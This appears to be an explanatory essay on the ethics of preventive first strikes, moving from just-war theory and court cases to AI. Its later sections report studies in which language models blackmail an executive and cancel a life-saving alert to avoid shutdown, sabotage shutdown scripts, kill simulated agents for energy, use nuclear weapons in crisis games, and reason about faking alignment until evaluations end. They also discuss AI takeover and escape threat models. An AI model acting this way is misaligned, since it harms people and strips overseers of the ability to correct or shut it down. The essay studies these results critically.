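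Statman considered treating the case as self-defence instead. A person may kill ten guilty attackers to save himself, so the numbers would matter less. This would also explain why the United States may not deflect an asteroid from New York to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of people, since Libya would not be attacking anyone. But Statman concluded that the argument fails, because a street cleaner or a child in the aggressive state is not responsible for the threat, and belonging to a dangerous group doesn't make someone a legitimate target.

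Another answer is that communities matter in their own right. Walzer calls their survival and freedom "the highest values of international society". Critics object that this puts communities above individuals. *'Supreme Emergencies', ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* replies that Walzer values a community only because it matters to its members, whose identities it helps to form.

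That may explain why losing a community is worse than losing the same number of scattered strangers. But B's community is just as important to B's people. If A exterminates B, it destroys the same kind of thing whose value was supposed to justify the attack. The argument works better for an attack that kills some of B's people but lets their community survive, which is the kind of attack Walzer had in mind when he wrote about the bombing of German cities.

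It is also unclear why only states should benefit from the exception. *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent* (Schwenkenbecher, 2009) argues that it can justify terrorism against innocent people. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer against the charge that he condemns terrorists while allowing governments to do much the same. Lund considers Walzer's exception consistent and very narrow, but even a narrow exception is dangerous if the people who apply it are frightened.

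### Where would the threshold be?

Some just war theorists think civilians have absolute immunity. Others, according to Primoratz in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, would override it only in an extreme case. Threshold deontology is the more general form of this second view. Deontologists think some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce a better result. Threshold deontologists agree, unless the result of refusing would be bad enough.

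Many people would not kill one innocent person to save two, but might do so to save a million. It is hard to say where between two and a million the prohibition stops applying. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) discusses the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's charge that any threshold is arbitrary, and that deontologists add one only to escape examples that would otherwise refute their view.

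One can reply that many useful distinctions lack sharp boundaries. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. But Alexander raises a stranger problem for the view. Suppose one may kill an innocent person to save 1,000 people, and 999 are in danger. A rescuer could make the killing permissible by moving one more person into danger, and then save all 1,000, including the person he had just endangered. A government in this position would have a reason to leave more of its own people exposed.

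The kind of threshold also matters. Suppose a state of 2 million people faces certain extermination, and its leaders could prevent it by killing innocent people in the state that threatens them.

| Rule | How many innocent people the leaders may kill |
|---|---|
| Rights give way once a million lives are at stake | As many as necessary |
| Rights give way only if the killing saves ten times as many | At most 200,000 |
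| The same rule, but extermination is only 20 per cent likely | At most 40,000 |

Under the fixed threshold, a state could kill 200 million people to save 2 million. The ratio rule avoids this, but it would never allow a people to destroy another of the same size. That seems a good reason to prefer it, though ten to one is as arbitrary as any other ratio.

Leaders may also be unsure whether the people they would kill are innocent. A common rule for such cases permits an act if the chance that it breaks a moral constraint is low enough. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that this cut-off also looks arbitrary. The rule could affect whether an attack is permitted on a missile crew who may not know what their leaders intend. It would not help A justify attacking a city, which is certain to contain children.

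### What two courts decided

Courts have had to decide whether survival excuses killing. In July 1884 four English sailors from a wrecked yacht were adrift and starving in an open boat. Two of them, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens, killed the youngest, Richard Parker, who was already very weak, and the three survivors ate his body. A ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the three would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and that Parker would probably have died before them.

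In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the England and Wales High Court ruled that two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy to eat him were guilty of murder. Earlier legal authorities had allowed killing from necessity, but by that they meant self-defence against an attacker. The judges quoted the seventeenth-century jurist Matthew Hale, who wrote that a man "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent". They denied that anyone has an absolute duty to stay alive, since a captain may have a duty to die for his crew.

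The judges also asked who should decide that a killing is necessary, and how he should compare the value of lives. If survival were a defence, the killer would answer both questions himself and benefit from his answers. These sailors had chosen the person least able to resist. One of the judges, Sir William Grove, added that the same argument would also justify further killings. If no ship had come, two of the survivors could have killed the third, and then the stronger of those two could have killed the other, so that three people might die to give the fourth a chance of surviving.

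Both objections apply to civilisations that kill from fear. A would decide for itself whether B had to die, and it would probably choose rivals too weak to retaliate. If A still feared two other neighbours after destroying B, it could use the same argument against each.

The judges expressly set war aside, so their judgment is not a precedent for it. Parker was also no threat to anyone, so he resembles B's civilians more than its army. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced this to six months in prison. Like Walzer, the Crown seems to have thought that people could do something terribly wrong under pressures that few could resist, though the judges, unlike Walzer, did not think the men ought to have done it.

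More than a century later, the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (1996) whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court found that a state must never target civilians or use weapons that cannot distinguish them from soldiers, and it called basic rules of this kind "intransgressible". It thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements. But it recognised every state's fundamental right to survival, and said it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

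The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and it passed only because the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* shows that they also disagreed about what it meant. Judge Guillaume thought that if the law gave no guidance, states remained free to act. Judge Fleischhauer would have said openly that a state could use nuclear weapons as a last resort. Vice-President Schwebel complained that the court had decided it had no opinion on the supreme issue of the age.

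*Declaration of President Bedjaoui* (1996) rejected Guillaume's conclusion. Bedjaoui denied that the court had left open the possibility that using nuclear weapons could be lawful, and held that a state whose survival is at stake must still obey the basic humanitarian rules. He added that a state that used nuclear weapons to survive might start an escalation that killed everyone, so it would be foolhardy to put its survival above that of humanity.

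Even on Guillaume's reading, the opinion does little to help A. It concerns self-defence, so A would first have to show that the law allowed it to use force at all, and it could not show this if its rival was merely able to attack. The survival of a state is also different from the survival of its people, since a conquered state can disappear while nearly all its citizens live. The court did not say that this would be a lesser emergency.

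### Counting both sides equally

Imagine an outsider who cares about A and B equally and counts the loss of either as 1. If A strikes and is sure to succeed, B is lost for certain. If A waits, B destroys it with probability r. The losses are therefore:

striking = 1; waiting = r

Since r can't be more than 1, striking is never better, and it is worse unless B is certain to attack. The same holds when strikes can fail, if the victim of a failed strike always hits back once, because both losses then shrink in the same proportion. Someone who accepts the dark forest argument, which puts survival first, has to mean A's own survival, because putting survival in general first would count against the attack.

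If A would destroy B in revenge while dying, waiting loses 2r, so striking is better when r is above one half. But A can avoid this loss by not taking revenge, unless it has made retaliation automatic and can no longer stop it.

Disarming B does much better on this count than destroying it. A strike on missile bases that killed 1 per cent of B's people and removed the danger would lose 0.01, so it would be better than waiting if r were above 0.01. This doesn't make the strike permissible, since some of the dead would be innocent, but it does mean that the impartial objection applies mainly to destroying B, which is also hardest to justify by appeal to liability or self-defence.

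To make destroying B come out ahead, A has to change something in the count.

| What A adds to the count | Loss from striking | Loss from waiting | Striking is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | r | Never |
| A gives B a fifth of the weight it gives itself | 0.2 | r | r is above 0.2 |
| B would also destroy nine other civilisations | 1 | 10r | r is above 0.1 |
| B has a fifth as many people as A | 0.2 | r | r is above 0.2 |

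Most people think that we may favour ourselves and those close to us to some extent. They would let a father rescue his own child from a river before two strangers, but few would let him drown a stranger to save the child. The asteroid example suggests that states have no greater freedom. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 1982 that people may give extra weight to their own interests. Shelly Kagan objected that, without some further limit, this would also permit people to harm others for their own benefit. Ordinary partiality doesn't include that permission, which A would need to justify destroying a rival.

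**Danger to others.** If B would destroy ten civilisations, A can defend the strike without favouring itself. Walzer's case against Nazi Germany depends heavily on the danger it posed to other countries. But A would need evidence that B threatens those others, and a B that might attack A out of fear may not be a danger to anyone else. The calculation should also include the danger Bedjaoui warned of. If A's own weapons had a 10 per cent chance of destroying the nine bystanders, the expected loss from striking would rise from 1 to 1.9, and r would have to be above 0.19. The bystanders might also come to see A as the greater danger.

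A might argue that B is worth less than A. If worth depends on numbers, a billion people could justifiably destroy a million whenever the chance of being attacked was above one in a thousand. If it depends on intelligence or culture, A has to answer the question in the Dudley case about how to compare lives, and A is hardly a neutral judge. A might instead argue that B is wicked, but a wicked government can rule many people who are not.

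Benbaji tries to favour the decent side without ranking its people above the others. He argues that a killing is worse if the killer believes the victim has no moral worth and thinks that killing on that basis promotes the good. The extermination of a small, decent people could then be worse than the deaths of 2 million innocent people in the state that threatened it. This might distinguish Nazi Germany from its enemies, but it would not distinguish two civilisations that are only afraid of each other, because B's attack on A would be no more dehumanising than A's on B. If A persuaded itself that B's people had no moral worth, its own attack would start to resemble the kind Benbaji thinks worst.

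### Danger without fault

A's best remaining argument may be that an innocent person can still be a threat to your life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined that you are at the bottom of a deep well and somebody throws an innocent man down it. If he lands on you, he will survive but you will die. You could disintegrate him with a ray gun as he falls. Nozick suspected that the usual ban on using violence against innocent people does not cover "innocent threats" like this man, though he left open what principle would explain this exception.

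Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991) argues that you may shoot a man who is falling toward you if he would otherwise land on you and kill you, even though he is not to blame. You have a right not to be killed, and he is about to violate it. Thomson concludes that he has no right against your killing him to prevent this. But you may not pull a bystander in front of you as a shield, because the bystander isn't about to violate anyone's rights.

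Michael Otsuka rejected this in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994), arguing that the falling man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be, so killing him is just as wrong. A falling stone can kill you without violating your rights, and the man has no more control over his fall than a stone has. McMahan's account supports the same conclusion, since it makes people liable only for threats they are responsible for. The disagreement is over whether someone who is doing nothing can violate a right. Many people who find Otsuka's argument convincing would still kill the man to save themselves.

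Even if Thomson is right, her principle covers only the people who are about to do the killing. Most of B's people will never fire a missile, so they are bystanders. B also differs from Nozick's falling man because it will be dangerous only if its leaders choose to attack, and until they do, there is no attack for A to stop. If B were about to attack because of a false alarm, the situation would be closer to Nozick's case, but Thomson's reasoning would cover only the crews about to launch the missiles, not the people in B's cities.

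In principle, a whole people could be an innocent threat. Suppose everyone in B unknowingly carried an infection that was harmless to them but would kill everyone in A, and they were all sailing to A's shores. If A could not turn the ships back, warn the passengers or isolate itself, Thomson's principle would seem to let A sink every ship, however many people were aboard, since each passenger would be part of the danger. Otsuka would not let A sink even one ship on this ground, and an impartial outsider would object if there were more people on the ships than in A. If some of B's people had stayed at home, even Thomson's principle would not let A kill them.

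## Does the reasoning carry over to artificial agents?

The reasoning about first strikes does not depend on the rivals being human. If an AI system chooses actions that serve its goals, and most goals give it some reason to keep running, then anyone who might shut it down is a danger to it, much as B is to A. However, AI systems differ from human rivals in ways that affect the calculation. An AI system might one day be able to prove that it will keep a promise, which no government can do. But it might also copy itself, act within seconds or become far more capable in a few months, and any of these could make it harder to coexist with.

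### Promises written in code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described how two rivals could cooperate without an enforcer, even if they will never meet again. He called his idea program equilibrium. Instead of choosing a move, each side writes a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Take the payoffs from the earlier repeated game: 3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both strike, and 5 for a side that strikes while the other holds back and gets 0. A submits this program:

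*If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, strike.*

If B submits the same text, both hold back and earn 3. If B submits anything else, A's program strikes, and B earns at most 1. So neither side can gain by changing its own program. Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can sustain roughly any outcome in which each side gets at least what it could guarantee for itself.

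Unlike the threat of later punishment, this works even if a first strike would be fatal, because A's program finds the planned attack in the text of B's program and responds before B does any harm.

The program is brittle, though, because two peaceful designers who wrote the same rule in slightly different words would attack each other. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program in 2019. In one version, it holds back 5 per cent of the time regardless of the other program. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. If both sides use it, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on. After about 20 layers on average, one of them holds back without running another simulation, and every layer above copies it. A program that always strikes would earn only 1.2 on average against this one, instead of the 3 each side earns when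 both hold back.

### Why today's systems can't make such promises

The leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Nobody can tell from the weights whether a system will keep a promise. Two copies of one network could check that their weights match, but a network's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and the software around it, so an identical network with different instructions might still attack. A would also have to know that B would actually use the network it had shown.

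Testing is a poor substitute for proof. A network that does not strike in 1,000 test cases could still strike about three times in every thousand, and a single strike can destroy A. The network may also behave differently during tests. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed every evaluation.

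Openness is risky too, because if B could study A's weights, it could search for a message that would make A surrender. Humans also have no source code to submit, so even a perfectly readable AI system would have to trust people it couldn't read in the same way. Program equilibrium is therefore more promising between two future AI systems than between an AI system and a human.

### Copies, speed and sudden gains

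Copies protect an AI system much as hidden submarines protect a state. Suppose a system has five hidden copies, and humans have an 80 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one. They would delete all five only about a third of the time. If the system's own attack would succeed 90 per cent of the time, then under the earlier formula for unequal sides, humans should strike first only if they think the system is more than about 68 per cent likely to attack.

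But copies also make the system very hard to disarm. A state can let inspectors count the missiles it has scrapped, but an AI system that hands over one copy can't easily show that there are no others. Humans who would have been content to disarm it may then see no safe option except trying to destroy every copy.

It is also less obvious what an AI system would count as its own destruction. A system that cared only about some goal other than survival might accept deletion if a copy or successor would pursue the same goal. The same system might resist retraining, which sounds milder, because retraining could leave it running but with a different goal.

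Speed takes away warning time, since a rival may be able to find and exploit a weakness within an hour. Sudden gains in capability create a severe commitment problem, because a weak system's promise may not bind the much stronger system it becomes.

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé applies the dark forest argument to alien machines. He argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AI, and that it would do best to destroy us on discovering us. In the game he uses, however, the attacker never misses, loses nothing by striking and gains by removing a possible future threat. Those payoffs would favour a strike by any kind of agent, so the result doesn't depend on the aliens being artificial. Naudé also recommends developing AI faster on Earth as a precaution, which would hasten the more immediate danger from our own AI.

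### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model a conflict between humans and AI systems whose goals differ somewhat from ours. An AI company owns its systems and may delete or retrain them. A system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth less to it than a replacement that shares 80 per cent, so the company has a reason to replace the system, and the system has a reason to resist. In the model, an attack by humans means shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely, while an attack by the system means permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals.

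| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Either side would gain 2,000 by attacking a peaceful rival, so each has a reason to attack even if it doesn't fear the other. Salib and Goldstein chose these payoffs partly because they make peace hardest to reach. They accept that the real situation might be more like a stag hunt, in which trust could be enough for peace.

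They argue that the threat of punishment would not deter a system that already expects humans to delete it. A legal right not to be deleted might help. In their example, humans still make the protected system work for them and earn 3,500, while the system earns 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. But this solution is fragile. The system needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone, so together they need more than 4,000. The amount they have to share is what a lone attacker would have earned, which is 5,000 in the example. If it were 3,999, no such right could prevent a war. Humans might also withdraw the right later.

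Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. A contract between humans and AI systems not to exterminate each other could not be enforced, because no court would survive a breach. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If every deal gives each side a payoff of 3, then after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

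This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals are needed to make trade worthwhile, but sometimes no number of deals is enough. If each deal counts δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If the two sides make a deal every day, they can discount the future by nearly 20 per cent a year and still prefer trade. If they make one a week, they can discount it by only about 3 per cent a year.

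A more serious problem is that a lone attacker gets nothing beyond the 5,000. An AI system that had removed humans could go on working, and its copies could trade with one another. If this earned it 3 a round, trading with humans instead would never earn it as much in total. Comparative advantage gives some hope that we would stay useful to a much more capable system. But Salib and Goldstein admit that a system might gain more by removing us if it was short of energy that we use to stay alive, or if it could win a war with almost no losses.

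Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual fear, because it turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still stable. Suppose the AI system thinks that humans are equally likely to attack or trade. Attacking is then worth 3,000 to it on average, and trading is worth half the total value of the deals. Trading is therefore better on average, or risk-dominant, only if the deals are worth more than 6,000 in total, which takes over 2,000 of them. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights would itself help by signalling that humans mean to cooperate.

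An AI system could also spend its earnings on weapons or on making itself more capable, until it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein answer that their model predicts war if AI systems lack these rights, so at worst the rights delay it. But they acknowledge that humans might have no chance of winning the delayed war. They would therefore recognise an AI system's contracts and property only while it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous. This condition, like any limit on a rising rival, works only if humans can detect a breach in time.

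### Removal without hatred

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much less hopeful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would probably kill us all without hating us. They expect training to produce strange goals that nobody chose, and they think very few such goals would be best achieved in a world full of people. We would be using land, energy and matter that the system could use for something else, and we could build a rival superintelligence.

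This last reason is closest to the logic of a first strike. Humans alone might be no match for a superintelligence, but we might build a second one that could match it. An attack to stop us from building it would be preventive.

But a superintelligence would not have to kill everyone to stop us from building a rival. It could take away the chips and factories we would need and otherwise leave us alone. A system indifferent to us would do this only if it took no more resources than killing us, and watching billions of people indefinitely might take more. Nobody can estimate with any confidence what resources either option would require.

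An artificial agent that spread through the solar system might lose very little by sparing us and leaving us our share of sunlight, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that a man with $170 billion won't necessarily give a stranger $77, about the same share of his wealth, just because he can easily afford to.

This is a good answer if the system is indifferent to us. But if it cared about us even slightly, it might accept so small a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would instil the right kind of concern. A system might care about something only loosely related to human welfare, and find a way to get it without living humans.

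Another objection is that perhaps no single system will get so far ahead. If capabilities grew gradually in many systems, an attacker would have to worry about the others, and people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that good behaviour from a system too weak to win is little evidence of how one that could win would behave, and that we wouldn't get a second attempt. How reassuring today's systems are therefore depends on how similar they are to later ones, which the two sides disagree about.

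### Sabotage between states

Governments may also fight one another over AI before any AI system is dangerous by itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating the world through AI. The sabotage might escalate from covert cyberattacks to the bombing of data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and hope that the threat of sabotage will deter states from seeking dominance.

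The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. A state relying on MAIM instead has to act before its rival succeeds, so it has to judge how close the rival is. This is harder than spotting troops massing on a border, because a decisive training run may look like any other heavy use of computers, and a better algorithm may not be visible at all. A state that expects sabotage will also hide and fortify its data centres, which its rival could mistake for preparations to seize dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states should agree on which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centres far from cities.

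*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an online essay, objects to basing stability on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. These would give states less to fear from a rival's progress, but they might not be enough for a government that expected to lose everything.

How much a government expects to lose depends on what it believes about AI. Suppose leaders think there is a 30 per cent chance that their rival would use AI dominance to destroy them. Sabotage would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the rival's project, but a 5 per cent chance of starting an equally disastrous war.

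| Chance that the rival's project succeeds | Risk of disaster if they wait | Risk if they sabotage it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 80% | 24% | 16% |

The leaders' opinion of their rival is the same in both rows, but they should attack only if they also believe in the technology. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, sets out the variables that could push states towards such an attack. The newsletter Import AI summarises the study's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter adds that warning policymakers how much AI could change the world might itself make a preventive attack more likely.

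Winning the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of tasks better than humans, might not end the danger. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a study of how states might respond to a rival's AGI, also considers a state that builds AGI first and then faces challenges to its lead. That state would also have a reason to attack preventively. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. This seems sensible if nobody can say how powerful AGI will be, because a country that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack.

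### Killing for energy

Researchers have begun to test how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, behave when something threatens their survival in a simulation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had models control agents on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it dies when it runs out. The researchers gave the models these rules and a list of available actions, including "attack and kill", but didn't tell them to survive.

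In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents had 20 units each and there was no food anywhere. Killing the other agent could therefore only delay death, though the agents could see only a small area and may not have ruled out finding food elsewhere. A variation added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, the agent's task was to fetch treasure, but it had to cross lethal poison to reach it.

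| Model | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, "game" instructions | Tried to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Two smaller OpenAI models also never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy. Some attackers were polite. One apologised and explained that it needed energy to survive. Another, responding to an agent that had already attacked it, added "No hard feelings". They sound like indifferent agents, but a model's polite words are weak evidence of what drives it.

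Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per figure, too few to settle much. If so, a model that never attacked in the trials could still have a true attack rate of nearly 40 per cent. Even GPT-4o's fall from 83 to 17 per cent could be chance, since a gap that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time if the extra sentence had no effect.

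The poison test also complicates their conclusion. GPT-4o usually attacked the other agent and usually avoided the poison, as if it wanted to live. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials, but it always headed into the poison when instructed to fetch the treasure, so its killing did not come from a wish to survive that outweighed everything else.

### Models with nuclear weapons

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested language models in a more elaborate conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both leaders announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident,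 without telling the other side.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. It reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a smaller nuclear action or threat. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a crisis built around the fear of a first strike.

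In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of the six open-ended games it played, counting both sides of its games against itself, but in all eight with a deadline. A model that looks safe when it has plenty of time may therefore behave differently when time is short. The games with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne can't be sure how much of the change came from the deadline.

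In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models gave preventive reasons for acting before the balance shifted, but some of that reasoning came from the scenario text. In one game, Claude noted that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". That game also gave the leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable.

When Claude played against a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. This shows that two networks won't necessarily cooperate just because they are identical. It doesn't refute Tennenholtz, whose programs can read each other and act on what they find.

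### Facing replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. In a more contrived scenario, the executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room, and most of the models cancelled the alert that would have saved him.

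*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey study, reprints parts of Anthropic's report, including the statement that the company knew of no such case in real use. The reprinted passages also describe the blackmail as an attempt to pre-empt an imminent act. They suggest that models might take preventive action against people who were not yet a threat, a possibility the blackmail scenario didn't test.

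The researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals, so the results don't show how often a model would choose harm if it had a harmless option. But some models resorted to blackmail even when the replacement would have pursued the same goals, which is hard to explain if models resist replacement only so that their task gets done.

### Instinct, story or instruction?

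These results have at least three possible explanations. The models may have something like a goal of survival. They may be continuing a familiar kind of story, since their training data contains a lot of fiction about desperate survivors and machines that refuse to be switched off. Or they may be following their instructions as they interpret them.

Ambiguous instructions clearly explain some of this behaviour, but not all of it. In another set of experiments, OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish some maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that the models they tested stopped doing this when the instructions said that allowing the shutdown took priority. But Palisade Research, which ran the original experiments, later reported that several newer models sometimes still sabotaged a shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

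The idea that models are continuing a story fits the Anthropic scenario well. In thrillers, an affair, a deadline and a single incriminating email usually lead to blackmail, and a model trained on many thrillers would have learned that pattern. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that this was a test. The model may behave worse when it thinks the stakes are real, or the runs may have differed in some other way that affected both what it wrote and what it did.

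A stable goal of survival should show up across different settings, and so far it mostly hasn't. The same model may kill for energy and then walk into poison, or stop killing when one sentence is added to its prompt. This suggests the models have no single, strong drive to survive, but it doesn't rule out weaker or more occasional tendencies. These models are all older than the leading systems of late 2026, which may behave differently.

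An AI system that is only imitating a frightened leader could do as much damage with real weapons as one that is afraid. But the explanation matters to someone trying to prevent the next attack. If imitation is the cause, different training data might fix it, while clearer instructions would help more if the model had misread its task.

Harm may also come from a system that isn't trying to survive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored and showed no evident hostility towards the company.

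Better experiments could separate these explanations. An experimenter could give a language model the choice that Liu and colleagues gave their human players, between a harmful button and a harmless one that is just as safe. The test could be repeated hundreds of times with different wording and stories. A model acting only to protect itself would have no reason to keep choosing the harmful button. If it chose whichever button suited the story, that would point to imitation.
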